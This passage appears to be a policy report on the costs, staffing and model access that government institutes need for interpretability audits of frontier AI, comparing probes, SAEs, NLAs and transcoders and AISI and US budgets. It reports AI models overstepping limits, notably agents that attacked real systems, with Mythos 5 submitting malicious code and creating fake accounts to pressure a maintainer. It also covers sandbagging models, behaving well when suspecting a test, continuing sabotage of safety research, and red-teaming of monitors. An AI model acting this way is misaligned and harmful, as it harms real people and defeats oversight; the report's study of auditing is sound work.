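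This limits what an auditor can gain from repeating cheap runs. If an agent succeeds in 13% of runs and the runs are independent, ten runs have a 75% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.87¹⁰). But the auditor would have ten different reports and no known answer to check them against. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and used another layer of automation to combine their findings, the success rate rose from 13% to 42%.

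### SAEs and cheaper white-box tools

An ordinary probe is usually a better choice than a sparse autoencoder (SAE) when the auditor can name the property in advance. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared probes with classifiers built from SAE features on 113 tasks. With plenty of labelled examples, a procedure that picked the most promising method for each task chose an SAE only 14 times, and adding SAEs to the options slightly lowered its overall performance. Google's results on harmful requests support the same conclusion.

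Other studies have reported good results from SAE classifiers. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) argues that these findings need not conflict, because the studies differ in their models, how they choose features and the methods they compare SAEs with. In one comparison, the SAEs' apparent advantage shrank once the ordinary probes could also combine information from several tokens. An auditor deciding whether to pay for an SAE should therefore check how good the cheaper alternative in the comparison was.

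A steering vector is about as cheap to make as a probe. An auditor runs pairs of contrasting prompts, such as ones that lead to honest and dishonest answers, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and adds the difference to the model's activations while it generates text. In AuditBench, steering towards honesty hindered the audits because the models often produced false confessions of misbehaviour, which misled the agent. A vector made from prompts that tend to draw out confessions worked better and beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 flaws.

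Activation oracles did equally well by that count. These are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as whether it thinks it is being tested. *AuditBench* includes one direct comparison with SAEs, on a model whose hidden flaw was scepticism about AI regulation. Auditors found the flaw in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 with an SAE, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with the best black-box tools.

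*Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that adding SAE features to an oracle's training barely improved results on auditing tests. It also gives a rare price for labelling a language model's features: about $1,000 for 45,000 good descriptions, or roughly 2 cents each. At that rate, labels would cost about $22,000 for an SAE with a million features and about $670,000 for a CLT with 30 million. Cost was one reason the researchers did not pursue this line of work further.

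### Problems nobody thought to look for

Supporters of SAEs reply that an SAE, unlike a probe, could show an auditor a concept that nobody had thought to look for. Smith and colleagues still recommend SAEs for this kind of exploration.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make the same argument for NLAs, saying that researchers begin the audit of a frontier model with only vague ideas about why it behaved as it did. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's output suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data where the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not. It is hard to see what question they could have asked an activation oracle to make the same discovery, and a direct question about Russian might have prompted the oracle to guess.

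Dictionaries may also have some advantages over NLAs. An NLA can invent details, while an SAE presumably has less room to do so because it does a simple calculation on the activations. A model may also be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a planted behaviour. Auditors who worry about such cases have a reason to use a dictionary as well as an NLA.

Cheap methods can also generate ideas, which weakens this argument. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases where an NLA had suggested the cause of a behaviour, including the answers in Russian. When they described only the behaviour to Claude Opus, it guessed the cause in each case. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier. Still, three of the four researchers had also worked on NLAs, so they had little reason to play down the method's value.

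A dictionary also can't show a concept it failed to learn, such as reward-model bias in Anthropic's game. Paying for a dictionary makes sense if it helps auditors think of possible causes that neither a person nor an AI model would have guessed from the behaviour alone. Few examples of this have been published, and a good one would justify the expense better than another benchmark score.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

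Karvonen and colleagues also tested interpretability tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. Their system runs a model on prompts taken mostly from real users' conversations, picks out something odd in its answers, and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. The system traced the mistake to the names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min". When it changed them to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. A complete investigation of this kind costs $1 to $2, or less than a tenth of that with a cheaper AI model as the investigator.

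The next experiment tested whether interpretability tools helped an agent predict which edits would change a behaviour. Activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs all failed to improve on reading the conversation alone. The result was the same with agents from three AI companies, and when Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to find better settings.

Planted flaws are probably easier to find because they stand out. If a model is hiding a secret word, the word may be active inside it even when it has not appeared in the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, which the tools typically pick up along with everything else there but do not single out. The NLA's descriptions stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed a behaviour.

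This test was also limited because the agents could read activations but not change them, which ruled out steering. An auditor can answer such questions by editing the prompt, so the test provides less evidence about questions that can't be answered that way.

Another reason for caution is that the way a quirk is trained into a model can affect how hard it is to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give 61 small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but some were still much easier to read than others. Quirks blended into a model's normal training were often harder to find than quirks added afterwards, as in most auditing games. The researchers got little valid signal from SAEs. Their models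 had only about a billion parameters, so the effect of the training method could be larger or smaller in frontier models.

Planted flaws could also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that their models had learned to sandbag directly, without needing to reason about it. A real model might have to work out when and how to underperform, and its written reasoning could reveal this. A success rate of 13% or 58% is therefore useful for comparing tools, but a government can't use it to estimate how likely an audit is to catch a real flaw.

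### Tasks that may justify a larger budget

A small budget is enough to find flaws that show up in ordinary answers, check for properties an auditor can name, and answer many questions about why a model behaved in a certain way. The costs below are rough estimates for a frontier model and exclude staff time and access.

| Tool | Cost | Best use so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent that questions the model | Around $1 per run | Flaws that the model shows or admits |
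| AI agent that edits prompts | $1 to $2 per behaviour | The cause of a behaviour already seen |
| Probe | Under $1 of chip time, plus labelled examples | A property the auditor can name |
| NLA for one layer | About $6,300 for the main stage of training | A motive the model doesn't state |
| SAE for one layer, with a million features | $430, plus $22,000 for labels | Leads for further questioning |
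| CLT with 30 million features | $1.1 million, plus $670,000 for labels | Tracing computations across layers |

At these low prices, an auditor can try the first three tools on almost any question before paying for the others. The auditor can also afford to test its methods on harmless models, which AISI's experience suggests is worth doing before a real audit.

Auditors seem to need access to a model's internals to answer some questions, such as whether it behaved well only because it suspected a test. In a safety test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, Anthropic's NLA found signs of this suspicion in 16% of cases, although Claude never mentioned it. An NLA or a dictionary may not be necessary, though. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a probe might detect the same thing, and that asking the model afterwards might also work if it answers honestly.

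The evidence that auditors need circuit tracing comes from a different task, spotting arithmetic mistakes, where Zhao and colleagues' attribution graphs clearly beat probes. An auditor who has to check how a model reached an answer, not just what it knows or intends, may therefore need transcoders for every layer. Neither AuditBench nor the games at Anthropic and AISI gave auditors a CLT, so they don't show whether the most expensive tool would find hidden flaws that the cheaper ones miss.

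## Public budgets, staffing and pay in government institutes

The most expensive item in the estimates so far is training and labelling a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for a frontier model, which would cost about $1.8 million. That is 2% of what the UK government gives its AI Security Institute (AISI) each year, but 18% of the US centre's budget. With almost any other tool, an institute would spend far more on people than on chips. People with the right skills are also hard to hire, because AI companies can pay them several times as much.

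### The UK institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), puts its funding at £66 million per financial year, or about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. It has more than 100 technical staff, plus others who work on policy, operations and strategy. In its annual report for 2025–26, DSIT (2026) gives the same count of technical staff and adds that AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

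Press reports sometimes give a larger sum. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprint of a New York Times article, says the institute has £360 million in government funding. The article doesn't give a period, but the sum equals about five and a half years of funding at the current rate.

AISI also has priority access to public supercomputers on which the UK is spending over £1.5 billion. AISI could use these instead of renting a thousand chips for a CLT, but only if the developer let its model's activations leave its servers. Otherwise, the developer would have to lend AISI chips or let AISI bring in rented ones. The supercomputers are more obviously useful for practising on open-weight models.

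The AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes its pay scale in job adverts. The scale below comes from its advert for *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, which had a closing date in July 2026. The pension column is 28.97% of base salary, the contribution rate given in the advert.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total pay | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150 to £35,150 | £65,000 to £75,000 | £11,500 |
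| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645 to £47,645 | £85,000 to £95,000 | £13,700 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380 to £53,380 | £105,000 to £115,000 | £17,900 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395 to £60,395 | £125,000 to £135,000 | £21,600 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | £21,600 |

The technical allowance nearly doubles the pay of the most senior specialists. AISI can offer it because these jobs sit outside the civil service's usual pay framework for digital and data staff, on the grounds that they need deep expertise in frontier AI. According to The Star, staff below the senior leaders can earn at most £145,000.

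Salaries probably take up a small part of AISI's budget. If 100 technical staff earned £110,000 each, their pay and pensions would cost about £12.8 million a year, or 19% of the £66 million budget. Doubling their salaries would cost another £11 million. AISI might have to cut other work to fund that, but it could probably afford higher salaries for a small interpretability team. The pay ceiling therefore seems to reflect civil service limits on individual pay more than a shortage of money.

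It is harder to tell how many of the 100 technical staff work on interpretability. AISI's seven examples of its research areas include cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment and human influence, but not interpretability. The closest match is the Model Transparency team, which AISI describes as working to keep evaluations and monitoring reliable as models become less transparent. If AISI divided its technical staff evenly among the seven areas and this team, each would have about a dozen people. That is only a guess, and the real team could easily be half or twice that size.

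AISI's sandbagging game shows that the institute can run experiments with white-box tools. The auditors in the game judged sparse autoencoders (SAEs) too much work even for models much smaller than today's frontier models, so they would have had more reason to avoid SAEs in a real audit of a frontier model.

### The US centre

The US government's centre began as the US AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards.

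Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's work on AI in fiscal year 2026, which ended in September. The statement accompanying the law reserves up to $10 million of this for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. CAISI had received the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

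*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), from NIST's own budget office, puts the centre's funding slightly higher, at $11 million. It also reports that the administration has asked to raise this to $28 million in fiscal 2027 while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $844 million to $729 million. The extra money would pay for testing commercial AI systems for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, for studying Chinese models, and for tracking AI progress. The list does not include interpretability, though some of the testing could involve it.

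Members of Congress have suggested other amounts. A bill that a House committee approved in June 2026 would authorise $20 million a year through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called this insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. The bill would only set a limit on funding, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money. In November, the Associated Press still put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year.

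If each employee cost $250,000 a year, including benefits and office space, a $10 million budget would pay for only 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The Associated Press calls the centre "tiny" and reports that people have left.

### The EU AI Office and smaller institutes

Comparable figures for staff who could carry out an interpretability audit are hard to find for the EU AI Office. If the office has too few, the European Commission can appoint independent experts. The Commission would still need some specialists of its own to choose the experts, set their questions and judge their answers, and it would be drawing the experts from the same small group as everyone else.

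The Star lists Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore as countries with similar institutes. Some of them save money by sharing software. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several national institutes use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations. Inspect helps with questioning models, which is the cheap part of an audit. A small institute would save more by sharing a dictionary, but it would need permission from the developer whose model the dictionary describes.

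### Chips as a share of public budgets

A CLT's share of a budget would depend mainly on how efficiently the chips run. The table uses $1.8 million for one CLT at 50% efficiency and $8.2 million at 7%, the rate in the only measured run. Both amounts include $670,000 for labels but leave out trial runs and storage.

| Annual budget | One CLT at 50% efficiency | One CLT at 7% efficiency |
|---|---|---|
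| AISI, about $88 million | 2% | 9% |
| US centre in 2026, $10 million | 18% | 82% |
| US centre under the House bill, $20 million | 9% | 41% |
| US centre under the administration's request, $28 million | 6% | 29% |
| US centre under Obernolte's amendment, $100 million | 2% | 8% |

AISI could pay for a CLT without much disruption, even at low efficiency. In a bad year, the US centre would have to give up most of its other work to pay for one. Its managers would find it hard to justify starting because they could not know in advance whether the price would be low or high.

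Any of these budgets could cover cheaper tools. An SAE for one layer with a million labelled features would cost about $22,000. The main training stage of a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in words, would cost about $6,300. The US centre could pay for both with 0.3% of its budget.

### The cost of an audit team

Suppose an institute sets up a team of one lead, five interpretability researchers and four engineers to audit two frontier models a year. On AISI's pay scale, the lead earns £145,000, three senior members earn £130,000 each and the other six earn £110,000 each. Their pay totals £1.195 million a year, and employer pension contributions add about £194,000. Assuming payroll taxes, office space and support add another 30% of pay, the team costs £1.75 million, or about $2.3 million, a year.

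Estimating the same team's cost at industry rates takes more guesswork. The Star reports that many AISI employees turned down "multimillion-dollar" packages at AI companies. These packages may include shares or cover several years, and were probably offered to the most sought-after candidates. The table therefore uses two assumed rates, $500,000 and $2 million per person per year, and keeps the other costs the same. At these rates, the team would cost $5.5 million or $20.5 million a year.

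| Tools used on two models a year | Computing and labels | Staff share at AISI pay | Staff share at $500,000 each | Staff share at $2 million each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes and 1,000 agent runs per model | About $2,000 | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Five labelled SAEs and two NLAs per model | About $250,000 | 90% | 96% | 99% |
| One labelled CLT per model, at 50% efficiency | $3.5 million | 40% | 61% | 85% |
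| One labelled CLT per model, at 7% efficiency | $16.3 million | 12% | 25% | 56% |

Staff are therefore most of the cost of an audit unless the team trains a CLT. Two CLTs a year would cost more than the whole team at AISI's pay, but even two inefficient ones would cost less than the team at the higher industry rate.

Low public pay can also increase compute costs. An engineer on AISI's pay scale who raised the efficiency of a CLT run from 7% to 50% would save $6.4 million on that run, more than thirty times the top salary. A government that loses such an engineer over pay could spend several times more on extra chips than it saved in salary. This applies only to the few audits that need a CLT, but an institute planning one could reasonably pay a great deal for a single experienced engineer.

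The staff cost of a narrow audit is also small. AISI's auditors spent 240 person-hours on their five models. At the costs assumed above and 1,650 working hours a year, that time would cost about $34,000 at public pay, or about $300,000 at $2 million per person per year. Given how many of the models they misjudged, an institute would probably want to budget more time.

### Skills in short supply

An audit team needs two kinds of expertise that few people combine. Its researchers must choose a suitable tool, notice when a dictionary has failed, and test whether a suspicious-looking feature affects the model. AISI's auditors distrusted a probe whose result was correct, and more compute would not have helped them.

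The engineers have to make the tools work on a model that runs across many chips, as Goodfire's engineers did for Kimi K2 Thinking. For a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), they would also have to coordinate more than a thousand chips. In an audit of a closed model, they would do this work on the developer's systems, with software they had not seen before.

A team that examines a developer's weights or activations also has to protect very valuable trade secrets. AISI employs its own security engineers, and its July advert lists duties that include protecting identities and secret keys, isolating computing environments and building tools to detect intrusions. The team of ten assumed above has no security engineer, so a smaller institute would have to add one or rely on the developer's security staff.

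A public team can do useful work without matching a developer's scale. A team of ten would not be unusually small: OpenAI's interpretability paper on GPT-4 and both of Google's Gemma Scope papers list ten authors or fewer. But the developers' teams could ask colleagues how the model was built and use software that other colleagues maintained.

The papers on training dictionaries for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet have 35 authors in total, a rough indication of how few people have done this work on large closed models. Staff at Google, Alibaba, ByteDance and Goodfire, among others, have related experience with open-weight models. Reliable counts of the whole field are hard to find. Researchers who learned the work on small open models are easier to hire because they are spread across universities and fellowship programmes. They would still need to learn the large-scale engineering, which few places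 outside the developers can teach.

### Vetting and residence

Security rules further limit who AISI can hire. Everyone AISI hires must pass a criminal record check and the UK government's basic personnel check, and AISI strongly prefers people who could also pass a counter-terrorist check. The security engineering job requires SC clearance, a higher level, and applicants for that clearance should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years.

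A researcher who has spent those years in San Francisco might therefore struggle to get clearance for such a job, even with a British passport. AISI says that only some roles need more than the usual checks, and that it may be able to hire people of any nationality. A 25-year-old American leads its red team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses. An interpretability researcher might be able to join under the same rules, though working with a developer's model weights or with classified information about threats could require a higher clearance.

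Delays in vetting matter most when a government needs help quickly. In *Building AI surge capacity*, the Institute for Law & AI (2025) argues that the US government has too few AI security specialists to respond to a national security crisis and lacks the hiring and clearance procedures to bring in outsiders fast enough. Federal hiring typically takes months, which is acceptable for a planned audit but too slow for an investigation into why a model attacked a real computer system. An institute could clear a reserve of outside specialists in advance.

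### Turnover

The US centre's directors have left quickly. The Associated Press reports that the centre hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. In July, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that his replacement, Chris Fall, had resigned after three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head, and the centre still had no permanent leader in November.

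The AI Security Institute has had a calmer year but has also lost experienced people from its daily work. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, who had helped build its technical research, gave up that full-time role at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In October, the institute was inviting expressions of interest in the post of research director. By late November, two directors had replaced the interim one (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026).

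None of this shows how long ordinary researchers stay, which matters more for an audit team. Some see the job as a "tour of duty", a fixed period of public service before they return to industry or academia. Suppose each member of the team of ten stays two years, and the institute takes six months to fill each vacancy. On average, two of the ten posts would be empty. If each new member also needed three months to learn the tools, the team would do the work of about seven people.

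Interpretability work may suffer more than other testing when people leave, because often only one person knows why a dictionary's training failed or which server setting corrupted the activations. A set of test questions is easy to hand over. Better records would help, as would overlapping appointments, which cost very little at public rates of pay. An extra three months of a £110,000 salary costs £27,500 before pension and overheads.

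### Why some specialists accept lower pay

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI has brought top technical talent into government while paying less than the private sector. Its chief scientist and its research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and Leung previously led OpenAI's governance team. Xander Davies, who runs the red team, chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard.

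AISI offers researchers some things that a company can't easily match. Its staff test models before release and can compare models from rival developers. It also tells applicants that they can publish their work, advise government decision-makers, and pursue research without pressure to support a product. A researcher who wants to know whether frontier models are safe may learn more there than at a university, where access to closed models is worse.

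This evidence comes mostly from people who accepted AISI's offers. Nobody has published how many candidates turned AISI down over money, how its offers compare with those for interpretability jobs specifically, or how many people left for better pay. The Star itself describes recruiting as a challenge. AISI has shown that a government can fill about 100 technical posts by offering mission and access, but those posts cover a wide range of subjects. Finding five people who have trained dictionaries for very large models could be much harder than finding five good software engineers.

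The attractions of government work also depend on things a government may not control. AISI can't force companies to give it models, so a developer could take away one of its best recruiting arguments by withholding them. The US centre has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press, and two former officials said that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Researchers who care about publishing or independence might see less reason to accept a pay cut to work there.

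Some candidates may have to give up shares as well as salary to join a government institute. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded AISI and now chairs it, had invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and The Star reported that its value could soon reach $900 billion. Hogarth called the decision "expensive". Employees of frontier developers who hold shares would face a similar choice if they wanted to audit their former employer, and no realistic government salary would make up for the loss.

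### Ways to find more expertise

Higher pay is the most direct remedy, and the UK shows that it can work within civil service rules by paying a technical allowance, without which AISI's top specialists would earn £74,605. Raising the ceiling to £250,000 for three people on an interpretability team would cost £315,000 a year more than paying them £145,000 each, or about 0.5% of AISI's budget. A £250,000 salary would still be far below a multimillion-dollar package and could cause resentment among other civil servants, but it might be enough for someone who wants to do the work and can't afford the present pay cut.

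In the US, Congress would have to change the hiring rules as well as the budget. Obernolte's bill would limit how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. He proposed an amendment to remove the limit, but withdrew that one too because he didn't yet know what the limit should be. If it stayed low, extra money could pay for chips and contractors but not for many more specialist staff.

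Temporary appointments suit people who don't want a career in government. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told Congress that the centre needed enough resources to attract talented people for tours of duty, because they could easily earn more in the private sector. AISI already borrows some staff from other employers on secondment, and DSIT has an exchange programme for outside experts. A secondee from an AI company would have the right experience, but would be a poor choice to audit that company and might be reluctant to offend a possible future employer. University researchers have fewer conflicts of this kind but less experience with very large models.

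DSIT has also set up a function to recruit leading AI specialists across government. This could shorten the search for candidates, but it does not change the five-year residence rule or the pay ceiling.

Grants let an institute draw on people it could not hire. AISI says it can provide more than £15 million in grants, enough to fund the ten-person team for eight and a half years. Outside researchers could use the money to build better tools on open-weight models, and AISI's staff could then apply those tools to closed models. The institute would still need specialists to judge the proposals and use the results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against AISI becoming a research funder because this might overstretch its technical staff, its most important asset.

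Automation may do more than any of these to reduce the number of people required. AISI appears to expect this, since its May 2026 advert for the Model Transparency team asked for people who could build and supervise AI agents and check the quality of their work. If agents halved the assumed team of ten, they would save about $1.2 million a year at public pay. They would help even more with the shortage of specialists, because five are much easier to find than ten.

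The remaining five would have to judge the agents' evidence well, because even Anthropic's combined runs missed the hidden problem more than half the time. Junior staff may find it harder to learn this judgement if agents take over the simpler tasks. The strongest agents also run on models from the companies that governments want to audit. An institute that used Claude to examine Claude would depend on Anthropic for both the model being audited and the agent auditing it, so it would be safer to repeat the important steps with a rival's model or an open-weight one.

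## How government testers' access to models has worked in practice

Even a public body with enough money and staff needs permission to examine a closed model. AISI is better funded than the other government institutes, yet in September 2026 it lost early access to at least one frontier model, apparently because the US government wanted to test new models first. At other times, AISI has tested unreleased models in some depth. But there appears to be no public case of a government institute or other outside evaluator receiving the weights or activations of a closed frontier model.

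### The models withheld from AISI

AISI announced in April 2024 that the UK and US institutes would test advanced models jointly and share access to them. Later that year they evaluated Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but did not release it to the public. AISI was the only government organisation outside the US to receive the model, and according to The Star, it released its findings six days after the announcement.

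The US government began limiting foreign access in June, when it temporarily barred foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). AISI was testing Mythos 5 by late July, so the restrictions did not block its access for long.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1, to approved partners only. According to Kelly's summary of a Financial Times report, the company had not submitted the model to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) before release, although similar US organisations had access. Jones (2026) writes in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed AISI.

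An explanation emerged on September 24, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, and described this as the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

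If the policy did cover every new model, it could explain why Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1 three weeks before the request became public. Anthropic said at the launch that it was working with the US government to give more partners access, both in the US and abroad. Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request, and Anthropic declined to comment.

*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) says Anthropic declined for the second time in a month to submit a model, but other reports name only Mythos 5.1. It is also unclear whether OpenAI held anything back. AISI published a test of GPT-6 Astra on September 28, but it may have run the test before the request or on a version already public.

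On October 11, The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its ban on Britain's testing of AI models after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister. The reversal covers unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Two of the companies and President Trump's representatives did not immediately answer Reuters' questions (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026).

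Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that AISI regained access after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. For Mythos 5.1, the gap was at least 40 days from the model's launch. When AISI received that model, if it did, does not appear to be public.

### A second government's permission

AISI had no legal way to regain access to the models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it relies on companies' goodwill because it cannot compel them to share models, and that only legislation could change this. But a British law might not have solved the problem in September, because Anthropic could have faced a British demand for access and an objection from the other government.

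It is also unclear whether Anthropic had become less willing to cooperate. In the same month, its chief executive called on governments to "pace the frontier" and the company promised stronger outside assessment of its models. A public auditor outside the US therefore depends on both the developer and the developer's home government, either of which can stop an audit. By contrast, the White House was asking for US agencies to go first.

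An interruption in access to the model would harm an interpretability audit more than a round of questioning. AISI needed only days to publish results on Mythos. If an institute had rented 1,350 H100s to train a CLT, a 17-day interruption would cost it about $1.6 million in rent for idle hardware, more than the $1.1 million the training itself should cost at 50% efficiency. At 7% efficiency, the training would take about 11 weeks, so an interruption would be more likely. The institute could save its progress regularly and negotiate a right to pause the rental, but it couldn't resume training without the model's activations.

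### What AISI has been able to examine

The UK's AISI gets more access to models than an ordinary customer. It tested Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards switched off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI used a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 for its *Investigating models for misalignment*. One of its teams has also attacked the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their AI systems.

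These are still mostly tests of behaviour. For example, AISI placed Claude models partway through an attempt to sabotage safety research and checked whether they continued it. Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 in 3% and Claude Opus 4.7 in none. AISI warns that models increasingly recognise evaluations, which makes such results harder to trust. A probe might help show whether Opus 4.7 stopped because it suspected a test, but AISI would need access to the model's activations.

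AISI's agreements with developers are voluntary. AISI has described collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI on model security, a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, and a partnership with Microsoft to test dangerous capabilities and safeguards and to research how society can withstand AI's effects. These public summaries list topics for joint work but don't mention any right to access weights or activations. The agreements themselves could grant more access than the summaries describe.

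The Star reported in May 2026 that AISI's researchers are not told how the top models are trained and created. This matters because searching the training data can reveal a hidden problem with little effort, as it did in Anthropic's auditing game. Without the data, AISI might have guessed why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English questions in Russian, but it could not have confirmed the guess.

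### Two investigations of Mythos 5

Two investigations in 2026 suggest what outsiders lose by working without activations. The first followed an incident in July, when AISI gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge and deliberately allowed them to access the open internet. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it, though AISI (2026) found that this caused no real-world harm.

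In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the situation in simulation, read the model's reasoning and asked it questions. Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

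Anthropic investigated four incidents from its own testing in which a misconfiguration left Claude models connected to the internet and they broke into real systems. Its researchers could read the models' activations as well as their text. For Mythos 5, the interpretability results "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.

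Resampling provided stronger evidence. The researchers restarted Mythos 5 from chosen points in the incident, changed what it had seen, and watched whether it acted differently. It kept attacking after they made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An outsider could do this without activations, given the transcript and permission to restart the model partway through. So AISI probably lost little in this case by not having the activations. But nobody outside Anthropic can check the interpretability results without them, and the next case might depend on such results.

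### METR's growing access to Anthropic

METR, a US non-profit, has had the deepest outside access on public record, deeper than any government's. In 2025 METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports using internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For a 2026 review, described in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also saw five passages missing from the public version, read a draft of Anthropic's internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

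In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. They also shared non-public information on how they used and monitored AI internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, this arrangement involved more direct access and more editorial independence than earlier ones. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks that spring attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

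Access did not deepen steadily. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's own August 2026 report, and they call the review relatively lightweight.

Anthropic has since gone much further. For the four incidents, it agreed to give METR transcripts from beyond the incident period and to let employees share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Begeek's *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder dans les coulisses de ses IA* (2026) reports that the team has six researchers, who can publish their conclusions with limited exceptions for sensitive information.

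Employee-like access could let METR use Anthropic's interpretability tools or run its own. That would be the closest an outsider has come to an interpretability audit of a closed frontier model, but METR does not appear to have published such work yet.

### Permission and publication

A developer can influence an audit without refusing access. In METR's project with four companies, any company could withdraw silently until it approved the use of its information. The companies could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR noted a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. The companies had no right to approve the final report.

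METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies affected the project's design and smaller decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but a government institute that relies on companies' goodwill would face the same pressures.

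Dependence on permission therefore threatens an audit's independence as well as its timing. One check is to publish the terms. Jurkovic and colleagues state at the start of their review that Anthropic could veto or redact it, that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that METR changed only minor points after Anthropic's comments. An institute could also publish the dates on which it requested and received each model. Readers would then notice an unannounced withdrawal or a gap like the one in September.

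### Weights on someone else's servers

An auditor without a copy of the weights has to trust that the developer's servers are running the right model. The developer might connect the wrong version by mistake, or change the model after the audit. For instance, AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, so its results apply to the released model only as far as the two are alike.

This affects independence more than convenience. After release, the auditor can send the same prompts to the audited version and the public one and compare their next-token probabilities. Small differences may come from the chips or software, but large ones would need explaining. A stricter check uses a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the weights that changes if any weight does. The developer would record the hash during the audit, and a trusted inspector would later recalculate it on the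 servers that customers use.

### Borrowed dictionaries and computing

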